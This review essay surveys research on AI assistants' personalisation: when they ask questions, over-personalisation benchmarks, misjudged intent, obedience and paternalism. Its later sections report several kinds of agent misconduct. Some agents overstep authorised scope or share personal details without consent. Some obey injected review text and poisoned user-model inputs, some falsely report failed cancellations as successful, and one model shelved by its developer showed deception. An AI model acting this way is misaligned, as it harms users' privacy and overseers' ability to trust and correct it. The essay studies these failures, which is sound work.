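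With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 needed about eight extra messages for each additional task it got right. That is worthwhile for booking flights but not for choosing music. More than half of its questions were unnecessary or repeated, so the instruction made it ask more without improving its choice of when to ask.

Human reviewers found that 96.6% of the simulated user's answers were faithful and gave away nothing extra. But the simulated user never gets annoyed, so the benchmark counts needless questions without measuring how they would affect a real user. The benchmark's hidden details are also facts and preferences, such as someone's usual restaurant, which an agent can look up. It doesn't test whether an agent can infer something no record settles, such as why a student keeps putting off an application.

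### Learning to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to choose which questions to ask. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its final description included.

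When allowed one question for each hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% for the original model. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%. The training therefore improved the model's questions but not its guesses. It was less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking. When the model could decide this for itself, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details.

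The team then tested the models with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered questions until they chose to stop. Everyone used both models, for a total of 456 rounds.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words read and written in the dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
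| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got a closer match. But its questions were about 21 words longer after adjustment, and people's answers were about 17 words longer, so counting questions alone would exaggerate the effort saved. The gain in similarity was also small on a scale where identical images score 1, and the study does not show whether people liked the images more.

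Questioning was also unusually easy here because participants could look at the photograph the whole time, whereas a person who asks for help with a presentation has no finished version to consult. The trained model has learned to find out what people already know they want, and only for images. Nobody has yet shown that the same training would help an assistant decide whether to ask about a motive.

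## Over-personalisation

*Over-personalisation* means using information about a user where it is irrelevant or repetitive, or where it distorts the answer. It can make an assistant's answer worse even when the information is accurate and the help comes at the right moment.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant's memory correctly records that the user likes music with a strong rhythm. Memory software commonly searches by similarity of meaning. The preference and the request both concern things to listen to, so the software retrieves the preference and adds it to the model's input alongside the request. The model tends to use the preference because it is there, and recommends fast tracks.

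Every statement in this example is true, but the search checked only whether the fact and the request were about similar things, not whether the fact should change the answer. Deleting the fact would be the wrong fix, because the fact would be useful the next time the user wanted music for a run.

### Irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, January 2026) tests for three types of over-personalisation, using 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people.

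The 418 questions for *irrelevance* call for no personal information. Most are on subjects the user has never discussed, but 100 are designed to draw out needless personal references, such as when a user who plays and coaches basketball asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for avoiding such references.

The *repetition* test uses 882 questions about different aspects of the users' interests. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. If three answers had pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the score would be 0.6. The measure is rough because good answers to related questions should overlap somewhat.

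For *sycophancy*, 400 questions test whether the assistant will agree with a false fact, an extreme opinion or a memory of something the user never said. In one, a keen gardener asks whether it is proven that gardening can remove all of a city's pollution within a week. GPT-4o-mini, using the MemU memory system, called this an interesting point and praised her roses and dahlias, an answer that scored 0.1.

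Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3, each without memory and with four memory systems. The simplest system, RAG, searches past conversations and adds the closest matches to the input. Mem0 first extracts important facts from the conversations. MemU and MEMOS also add summaries, descriptions of the user or links between events.

Every memory system lowered every model's overall score. The smallest drop was 26.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with RAG, and the largest was 61.1%, for the biggest Qwen3 model with MEMOS. But the paper's overall scores don't all follow from its detailed scores by the same formula. Weighting the three types equally throughout still gives large drops, between about 32% and 54%.

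The detailed scores for GPT-4o-mini show where the losses occurred (higher is better):

| Type of question | No memory | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MEMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated subject | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| False fact | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Extreme opinion | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
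| False memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |

A model without memory scores almost perfectly on irrelevance because it has no personal facts to mention, so adding memory was bound to lower the score. Reviewers also kept a question only if they found the answer written with memory inappropriate compared with the one written without it. The scores therefore measure how models handle questions already known to cause over-personalisation, and are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

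The prompts probably also increased over-personalisation. The paper describes them as neutral, but they tell the model to act as the user's friend and, when relevant, to use memories to make the answer "personalized and engaging".

### Why more elaborate memory did worse

Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems over-personalise more. Their results support this most clearly for irrelevance. However, GPT-4o-mini was no less sycophantic with RAG than with the other memory systems, and the two smaller Qwen3 models gave their most repetitive answers with RAG.

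One cause of the irrelevance is that the systems almost always returned memories, even when a question had no connection to anything the user had discussed. Most of the memories returned for such questions were poor matches. When a user called Evan asked what role young voters play in elections, MemU retrieved five memories, including that he had children, liked focusing on small wins and was making healthy swaps. GPT-4o-mini then told him that every young vote was a small win, just like his healthy swaps, and asked whether his children were interested in elections yet.

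The Evan example also suggests why summaries do more damage than records of conversation. A summary such as "Thinks focusing on small wins sounds like a good approach" can be attached to almost any subject, unlike a remark about a particular recipe. The insights in a behaviour lattice are even more general, and DAWN retrieves two of them for every task that passes its filter, even if they fit poorly.

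How memories are presented to the model may also matter. In one example, a user asks for budgeting strategies that anyone could adopt. The input includes a long list of preferences about adoption, painting and running, some of them a friend's. It ends by instructing the model not to violate any of the user's preferences and to explain briefly how it avoids doing so. A model that followed this instruction would have to discuss the preferences even if none were relevant to the question.

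Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. After adjusting for length, they found that Qwen3-8B gave memories more than twice as much attention as the question. This fits the explanation that retrieved facts crowd out the request, but attention weights alone don't prove what caused an answer.

Systems with better recall do not necessarily over-personalise more. On a separate test of remembering past conversations, MEMOS answered 77.9% of questions correctly, RAG 48.7% and Mem0 6.1%. Mem0 still over-personalised heavily despite its poor recall.

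### Deciding whether a preference applies

RPEval, the benchmark from Feng and colleagues, tests the decision that went wrong with the sleep audio. It also dates from January 2026. They describe three kinds of assistant by how each estimates the user's intent *i* from a request *q* and a memory *m*:

- Without personalisation: P(*i* | *q*) ∝ match(*q*, *i*) × P(*i*)
- Literal: P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ match(*q*, *m*, *i*) × P(*i* | *m*)
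- Pragmatic: P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The literal assistant looks for an intent that fits both the request and the memory. The pragmatic assistant considers how likely this user is to phrase the request this way given a particular intent.

Suppose an agent estimates from its memory that there is a 70% chance the user wants rhythmic music and a 30% chance they want something calm, and the user then asks for help sleeping. A person who wanted rhythmic music would make that request perhaps 1% of the time, while a person who wanted calm audio might make it 20% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.007 for rhythmic music and 0.06 for calm audio. The wording of the request therefore outweighs the remembered preference, though both count, and the chance that the user wants calm audio is about 90%.

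Each basic test item pairs a request with one preference. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support a more general answer, or let it dominate the answer. In a harder version, the model makes this decision for several preferences at once. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions:

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | All single preferences | Several: each preference | Several: all correct |
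|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 66 | 56 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 53 | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 51 | 39 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 38 | 39 | 6 |

GPT-5 was right only 12% of the time on preferences it should have ignored, while guessing would be right a third of the time. It therefore strongly tended to use whatever it was given, even though the prompt instructed every model to judge whether the memories applied.

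Feng and colleagues tested four models from three developers, too few to establish their inference that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worst when all of several preferences were irrelevant, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, had the lowest score for ignoring irrelevant preferences in the single-preference test.

### Newer models and real users

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in August. They built 200 artificial users from anonymised social media activity and gave each a history across several apps. Five of their tests measured restraint. In one, the assistant had to recommend a hotel without bringing up the user's earlier interest in facial surgery.

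| Test of restraint | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary | Claude Opus 4.8, searching files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 |
| Sensitive event in the user's life | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Personal context now unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
| Same interest in repeated chats | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 80.5 |
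| Same interest in a social feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 61.3 |

Jiang and colleagues expected an "over-personalization tax", in which models that use personal context better also overuse it more. Replacing the full history with a summary lowered GPT-5.5's score on four of the five tests but raised Gemini's on all five. The baseline here was the full history, whereas OP-Bench's baseline model had no personal information. A summary adds facts to a model that had none, but it can hide distracting or sensitive details from a model that would otherwise read everything.

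These tests rely on constructed users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) instead had people judge answers to questions they had actually asked ChatGPT. Each participant put together a profile from their ChatGPT account and details of their recent life. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once without. The researchers kept 821 judgements from 87 people.

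| | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use memory only if it would clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Told to use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Told to use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, people preferred answers with memory to answers without it for Claude (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT (44.1% to 34.9%). For Gemini, they preferred the answers without memory (59.5% to 30.7%). So the same kind of information helped or hurt depending on how the model used it.

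The figures apply to questions where memory made a substantial difference, because the researchers selected the 15 most affected pairs from each person's 100. The preferences were somewhat unstable. When ten participants repeated their judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The gap of less than three points under the cautious instruction could easily be chance, but the gap of almost 15 points under the most aggressive one is less likely to be.

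Automated judges chose answers that used memory more often than the users themselves did. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 81.1% for Skywork, a model trained to score answers. This fits the earlier finding that researchers often rejected actions tied too closely to their own papers, although an automated judge had favoured those actions. A company that tuned its assistant to score well with such judges would probably end up with more personalisation than its users want.

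### What the remedies cost

An assistant that ignored its memory would never over-personalise, so a remedy also has to be judged by its effect on useful personalisation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested a remedy that changes neither the model nor the stored facts.

Many assistants put all their stored facts about a user into the input as one plain list. Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort the facts under headings first. For example, "User has diabetes" goes under *health* and "User's trip is in May" goes under *schedule*. One version used 11 fixed headings. Another could add one or two more, such as *family*, when several facts seemed to need them. A third divided each heading into subheadings.

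The seven models tested include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2. Leakage means that facts from one part of a person's life inappropriately affected an answer about another part. The last column shows how often the models failed to use a fact that would have helped.

| Method | Leakage | Failure to use helpful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
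| Flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Headings and subheadings | 52.0% | 21.0% |
| Only facts that closely match the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| Instruction to ignore memory unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| The same instruction with flexible headings | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Detailed safety instructions | 42.6% | 22.0% |
| Detailed safety instructions with flexible headings | 41.7% | 20.9% |

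Flexible headings reduced leakage for every model, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Usefulness appeared to rise slightly, though the gain could be due to chance because that test had only 100 requests, and there was no sign that usefulness fell. Supplying only close matches more than halved leakage, but the models then missed most of the chances to help. The instruction to ignore memory also cut leakage sharply, and the models missed fewer of those chances. However, it raised the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to use helpful facts from 0% to 47%.

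The detailed safety instructions reduced leakage more than the headings did, and the answers were about as useful. But the instructions were based on the grading criteria, so they may work less well elsewhere. The leakage rates are also higher than a user would see in single answers, because a model failed an item if any of three attempts was bad.

Headings work best when each fact clearly belongs to one part of life. In the sleep example, the taste for rhythmic music would go under *personal*, and a request about sleep is closer to *health*, so the model would have a hint that they don't belong together. But the models put far more facts under *personal* than under any other heading, and the headings provide no such hint within that group. The test also used small memories of up to about 16 facts, so it doesn't show how well the method works with hundreds. The headings barely affected sycophancy,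 which remained at about 95%.

Hu and colleagues tried filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. They report that no method greatly reduced over-personalisation while preserving recall, but in their GPT-4o-mini results, MA-RAG did both when used with MemU. MA-RAG turns retrieved memories into short notes relevant to the question. It raised MemU's average score across the three types from 42.5 to 53.4, while recall stayed at 56.8%. With MEMOS, giving the model worked examples of how to discard irrelevant memories raised the average from 43.6 to 55.7, but recall fell from 77.9% to 69.4%. Recall is only a rough measure of useful personalisation, since an assistant can remember where someone went on holiday and still give them poor travel advice.

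Feng and colleagues turned their pragmatic account into a method called RP-Reasoner. It lists possible intents and has a language model write the request the user would likely have made for each. It ranks the intents by how closely these requests match the real one, ranks them again by how plausible they are given the user's history, and picks the intent with the best combined rank. The printed formula for the first ranking gives the closest match the worst rank, so an implementation needs to reverse that order.

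When an item included several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly in 24.0% of RPEval's items, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary prompt. On problem cases from a commercial assistant, it raised the share handled correctly from 48.2% to 73.4%, whereas reminding the model to check relevance lowered the share to 12.6%. RP-Reasoner left out useful preferences slightly more often, and it requires extra computation before each answer.

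### Coffee shops and golf courses

Google warned users about over-personalisation when it launched Personal Intelligence. In the announcement, Woodward described it as the model connecting unrelated topics, and asked users to give such answers a thumbs-down. Users can also regenerate an answer without personalisation.

Google's accompanying paper uses the term "tunnel vision" for relying too heavily on a personal inference where it isn't appropriate, MediaPost reported. The paper's example is a user who loves coffee shops and asks the model to plan a trip to Australia. According to Techlicious, the model may then build the itinerary around coffee shops. The user does love them, but they are probably not the reason for the trip.

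Woodward gives another example that looks similar, but here the error comes from a false inference about genuine photos. Hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the person loves golf, when they go because they love their son.

The two mistakes need different corrections. The assistant has to learn when to leave out the coffee lover's record, which is accurate. Sorting the golf parent's record under a heading would not correct it, because the record itself is wrong. A better test of relevance would not help either, because a love of golf, if the parent had one, would be relevant to a request for weekend ideas.

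Woodward suggests telling Gemini, "I don't like golf." That removes the false preference but does not tell Gemini the real motive. The parent may well want a hotel near a golf course when their son has a tournament.

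## Misjudged intent

*Misjudged intent* means acting on a wrong inference about what the user wants or has permitted. Gemini's inference that the golf parent loves golf does harm only when the assistant acts on it, for example by booking a round for a Saturday when the son isn't playing.

Software can misjudge a person's intent by misreading a record, drawing too broad a conclusion from accurate records, or attributing real behaviour to a motive the person doesn't have. It can also infer the motive correctly but choose an unsuitable action.

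### From a phishing email to a wrong action

GUM recorded the contents of a phishing email as a participant's own interest, and the participant said it was fairly confident in that inference. GUM had accurately observed the email in the inbox, but it mistakenly treated something a stranger had sent as evidence of what the recipient cared about.

The sender presumably knew nothing about GUM. But Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could write messages to change someone's user model and mislead every application that relies on it. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page to redirect a model that reads it. A false proposition can do damage for longer than an ordinary injection, because it may stay in the store after the user deletes the email.

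In DAWN's spring-break case, Zhao and colleagues report that the student accepted the insights as a picture of her at that moment, but not of how she sees herself. The screenshots weren't misleading, but they covered only her holiday, so the model could have read every one correctly and still misjudged her. Comparing days would not have helped, because a holiday habit could recur every day and look permanent, and more screenshots from the same week would have made the mistake look better supported.

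The software inferred that one participant browsed social media when she was under pressure. Zhao and colleagues attribute this error to reading too much into unconscious behaviour. The software could have tested the inference by checking whether she browsed just as much on calm days.

No agent acted on that insight, because her part of the research tested only statements. An agent that did might have scheduled breaks to relieve the pressure. She might have enjoyed the breaks anyway, and an assistant that learns from reactions could have taken her acceptance as confirmation of the insight.

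Even a correct explanation can lead to the wrong help, as may have happened with DAWN's low-rated offer to draft parts of a fellowship application.

### How errors combine

DAWN gives its agent two insights for each task. Suppose each has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the other. The chance that both are right is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so the agent would work from at least one wrong insight in about 44% of tasks.

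| Insights the agent relies on | All right, if each is 75% likely | All right, if each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 56% | 81% |
| 4 | 32% | 66% |
| 6 | 18% | 53% |

The 75% figure is only illustrative, because Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on a scale rather than counting insights as true or false. Two insights from the same lattice are also unlikely to be independent, because they can rest on the same misread observation. In the extreme case, where they are always right or wrong together, both would be right 75% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, compared with both wrong 6% of the time if they were independent. The user would see fewer flawed proposals, but the flawed ones would probably be worse, because neither insight would offset the other.

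The agent then has to turn the insights into suitable help. If it does that correctly 80% of the time when both independent insights are right, every step goes right only 45% of the time. However, a wrong insight doesn't always spoil the result, and an agent could favour actions that would still be useful if one insight were false.

### When obedience is safer

An assistant could avoid many of these errors by doing what the user says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the drawbacks of such obedience. In its mathematical model, a person gives a robot (meaning any autonomous system) an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot's goal is to achieve the outcome the person wants, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good.

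The value of an action depends on its features and on how much the person cares about each one:

value = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + ...

The robot can see the features *f*, but has to estimate the weights *w* from the person's orders. Suppose a student with a fellowship application cares equally about its quality and about keeping her own wording, so both weights are 1:

| Action | Quality gained | Own wording kept | Value to her |
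|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Proofread it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rewrite it | 3 | 0 | 3 |

People sometimes give orders that don't serve them best. In the model, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(value / β), where β measures how unreliable the person is. When β is close to zero, the student almost always asks for proofreading. When β is 2, as in most of the paper's simulations, she asks for it 45% of the time and for each of the other actions 27% of the time.

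Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and then takes the action that looks best. They call the expected gain from the second approach the *autonomy advantage*:

autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than an obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying, since the two perform equally whenever it obeys. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can learn what the person cares about from a long series of them. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot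 can eventually gain, though it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

These results depend on the robot having the right list of features. Simulated robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Those with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

The fellowship example shows why. If the robot's model includes only quality, leaving the application alone scores 0, proofreading scores 2 and rewriting scores 3. The robot will rewrite the application if it thinks the student wants quality, and leave it alone if it thinks she dislikes quality. No weight on quality makes proofreading the best choice, so the robot will never proofread, however often she asks.

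Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether any weights it would estimate from that order alone would lead it to the same action. This should almost always be the case if the list is complete, so if it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

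The theorems don't show that DAWN would serve people better than an obedient agent, because they assume that people have fixed preferences and make random errors, and because DAWN learns from screenshots instead of orders. Two insights also leave out most of what matters in any task, so DAWN may be closer to the robot with missing features, although DAWN's language model can fill some gaps from general knowledge. Adding insights might not help, because language models often use irrelevant facts, whereas the simulated robot learned to give irrelevant features no weight.

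The check for missing features would be easier to adapt. Before acting on its insights, an assistant could test whether they explain the user's recent requests. If the student keeps asking for proofreading but the insights imply that she wants a rewrite, the assistant should proofread. Milli and colleagues similarly recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable, though in the long term they should decide intelligently when to follow orders.

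### When the goal is right but the action isn't allowed

Suppose the student's agent correctly infers that she wants to meet tonight's deadline and submits the application without her agreement. A better model of her motives wouldn't prevent this, because the agent treated knowing her goal as permission to act on it.

Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, measured this kind of overstepping in simulated bookings, such as flights and restaurant tables. Each user told the agent to ask before sharing two particular personal details. To succeed, the agent had to make the right booking, share only what the service needed, get any required consent or approval, and report truthfully. The table shows five of the 17 models Liu tested:

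| Model | Chose the right option | Met every condition | Shared a detail without required consent | Necessary questions asked | Unnecessary questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 90% | 82% | 2% | 82% | 0.03 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69% | 40% | 27% | 45% | 0.06 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 67% | 30% | 27% | 42% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 65% | 43% | 15% | 57% | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48% | 33% | 16% | 66% | 2.44 |

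Across all 17 models, the most common breach was sharing a detail without the required consent, which agents did in 22% of episodes. Granite-4.2-30B chose the right option in about two-thirds of the tasks, but failed at least one other condition in more than half of those.

The booking site influenced what the agents shared. Adding two unnecessary "recommended" fields to a form raised the share of episodes in which an agent sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%, with the user's goal and instructions unchanged. When a review instructed AI assistants to provide a personal detail, the detail reached the provider in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without such a review.

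Liu tested only models with downloadable weights, and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. Stronger commercial agents may do better, but their developers have also measured overstepping. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

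OpenAI also compared models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The figures below are failure rates. Auto-review is an automated check that can refuse an agent's action.

| Model | Without auto-review | With auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

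These rates don't apply to ordinary use because the tasks were deliberately difficult. OpenAI also chose the tasks on which it compared its own model with competitors'. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more typical work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

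The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, showed why that caution was needed. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting its actions.

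Those two faults are worse together, because a user can object to an unauthorised action only if the agent reports it. Liu's agents had a similar problem when a website obstructed a cancellation. In 184 of the 440 failed cancellations, the agent told the user it had succeeded.

### Catching a wrong guess

The most direct remedy for a misread goal is to show it to the user. GUM lets users edit, delete or add propositions, so the recipient of the phishing email could remove the false interest. But users have to notice a mistake first, and people rarely used the editing controls in the earlier test of Poppins. One participant in the field study of Gumbo wanted it to ask about propositions it was unsure of, such as whether the participant knew how to use PowerPoint, but acknowledged that its unchecked assumptions had eventually led to useful suggestions.

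If GUM asked the user questions only when its confidence was low, it probably would not have asked about the phishing email. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that GUM could instead ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. That could catch a sudden interest in a stranger's investment scheme, though GUM might also ask about a real new hobby. They also suggest filters like those for spam, which would catch some malicious messages before GUM read them.

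An assistant can also decline to infer a motive when it has too little evidence. In the calculation above, using only insights that are 90% likely to be right would raise the chance that both are right from 56% to 81%. DAWN's prompts do the opposite by requiring a minimum number of insights. Before an assistant describes a habit as lasting, it should have evidence from different settings, such as term time and a holiday. A large amount of evidence wouldn't be enough, because the spring-break recording could have contained thousands of consistent screenshots. Waiting for evidence from a second setting would leave the assistant with less to offer in its first weeks.

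Neither remedy keeps an agent that has read the goal correctly from overstepping. To avoid overstepping, the agent has to stop and ask before taking steps that are hard to reverse or that the user has reserved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about routine matters but waits before making consequential decisions. This approach seems reasonable, provided the model can tell which decisions are consequential.

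Liu's results suggest that agents can ask the right questions without burdening users. A simple rule-based program met every condition and asked no unnecessary questions. Another program, which asked about everything, also succeeded every time but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. Among the language models, those that succeeded more often tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions. GLM-4.7-Flash asked more than two per task and still missed a third of the necessary ones.

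Giving two of the models a checklist of the conditions, or hiding promotions, reviews and optional fields from them, raised success by at most 9 percentage points. No prompt or filter eliminated the consent violations. Developers could instead withhold a reserved detail, such as a passport number, from the model until the user approves its release.

### Helping without inferring a goal

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) proposes a programming assistant, Empower, that doesn't try to infer the user's goal. It writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

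*Empowerment* measures how much someone's actions influence what happens next. Ellis and colleagues define it as the mutual information between a person's next piece of text and the future text, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When the programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it has little influence, so the assistant might as well type it.

To train the assistant, they took existing programs, cut each one at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. The training example was the longest continuation that satisfied:

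−log₂(probability of the whole continuation) < η

Here η sets how predictable the text has to be. When η is 0.32, the text's combined probability must stay above about 0.80. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.90, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.36. The training example therefore ends after three pieces, and the assistant learns to leave the fourth to the programmer.

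Eighteen people tested Empower on one of two programming problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same small Llama model, but one had Empower's training, while the other did not and was limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
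| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 people. The paper's *p*-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.03, so the preference is still significant, but the difference in relevance is not. People accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so Empower's main advantage may have been that it interrupted them less. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may partly explain why people deleted less of its text.

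Simulations provide some evidence that where a suggestion stops matters, as well as how long it is. When another language model acted as the programmer, Empower led to more correct programs than assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length. But every test used competitive programming problems, which state the goal in full. Ellis and colleagues also didn't compare Empower with an assistant that infers goals, so the study doesn't show which approach serves people better.

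Empower would avoid the spring-break mistake because it doesn't model anyone's character. For the fellowship application, a similar assistant might fill in the student's name and university, then stop at the question about her research plans. But it also couldn't offer what people liked most about DAWN. The doctoral student was not about to type a list of questions her committee might ask, so an assistant that only completed predictable text would not have suggested one.

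Predictability is also a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to do. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could automatically take actions the user would predictably take. That could be useful for opening the same three documents every morning. But people also predictably click "Confirm" at the end of a purchase, and the button is there so they can decide not to buy.

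## When an inferred need conflicts with what the user asked for

One participant in the test of DAWN liked to cook with friends. The software inferred from his screen recordings that the cooking was in tension with his research, and its insight presented this as harmful. "I was like, do I have a problem?" he told Zhao and colleagues, and wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. He agreed that the two activities were in tension, but not that this was bad.

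The insight combined a description, that evenings spent cooking leave less time for research, with a judgement, that he would be better off cooking less. Recordings can support the description, and he can confirm it. More screenshots could not establish the judgement, because it depends on how much he values his friends' company compared with progress on his research. Someone who accepted the same description could equally advise him to take on less research.

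Someone who accepts the description but rejects the judgement can't express that with a single accuracy rating. The software could instead store only the description and ask the user whether the tension bothers him.

DAWN's agent can write to a user's calendar, so if it had acted on the judgement, it might have filled his evenings with research sessions. That would be *paternalism*, overriding or redirecting a person's choice because someone else thinks it is for that person's good. Zhao and colleagues recognise the risk, but they don't want to remove every judgement about what would be better, because the system would then reinforce whatever the user already does, as the smart pantry did with the Doritos. An agent therefore needs a rule for when the inferred need conflicts with the request.

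### Letting the request decide

The simplest rule is to do what the user asks. The best argument for it is that people usually know more about their own lives than anyone advising them. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) associates this defence of free choice with the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. The participant knew what those evenings meant to him, while the software had information only from his screen.

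*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a formal account of how AI can help or wrong people, treats changing someone's options for their own good as unjustified if any of three conditions holds: the helper has misjudged the person's goals, the person is acting on well-informed and considered values, or the helper could have given the person the relevant information instead. Filling the participant's evenings with work would probably have met all three.

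The condition about information is especially demanding for an AI assistant, because it can nearly always tell the user what it has noticed and so has little excuse for acting on an inference without saying so. The paper makes an exception for choices too minor to affect a person's real freedom or idea of a good life, which might include the order of items on a to-do list.

The main objection to following requests is that a request can come from a habit the user wants to change. The student who has ChatGPT do her homework asks for it explicitly, but she may be unable to pass an exam later as a result. Sunstein calls the costs that people impose on their future selves because of poor information or behavioural biases *internalities*. An assistant that always complies also makes the habit easier to keep up.

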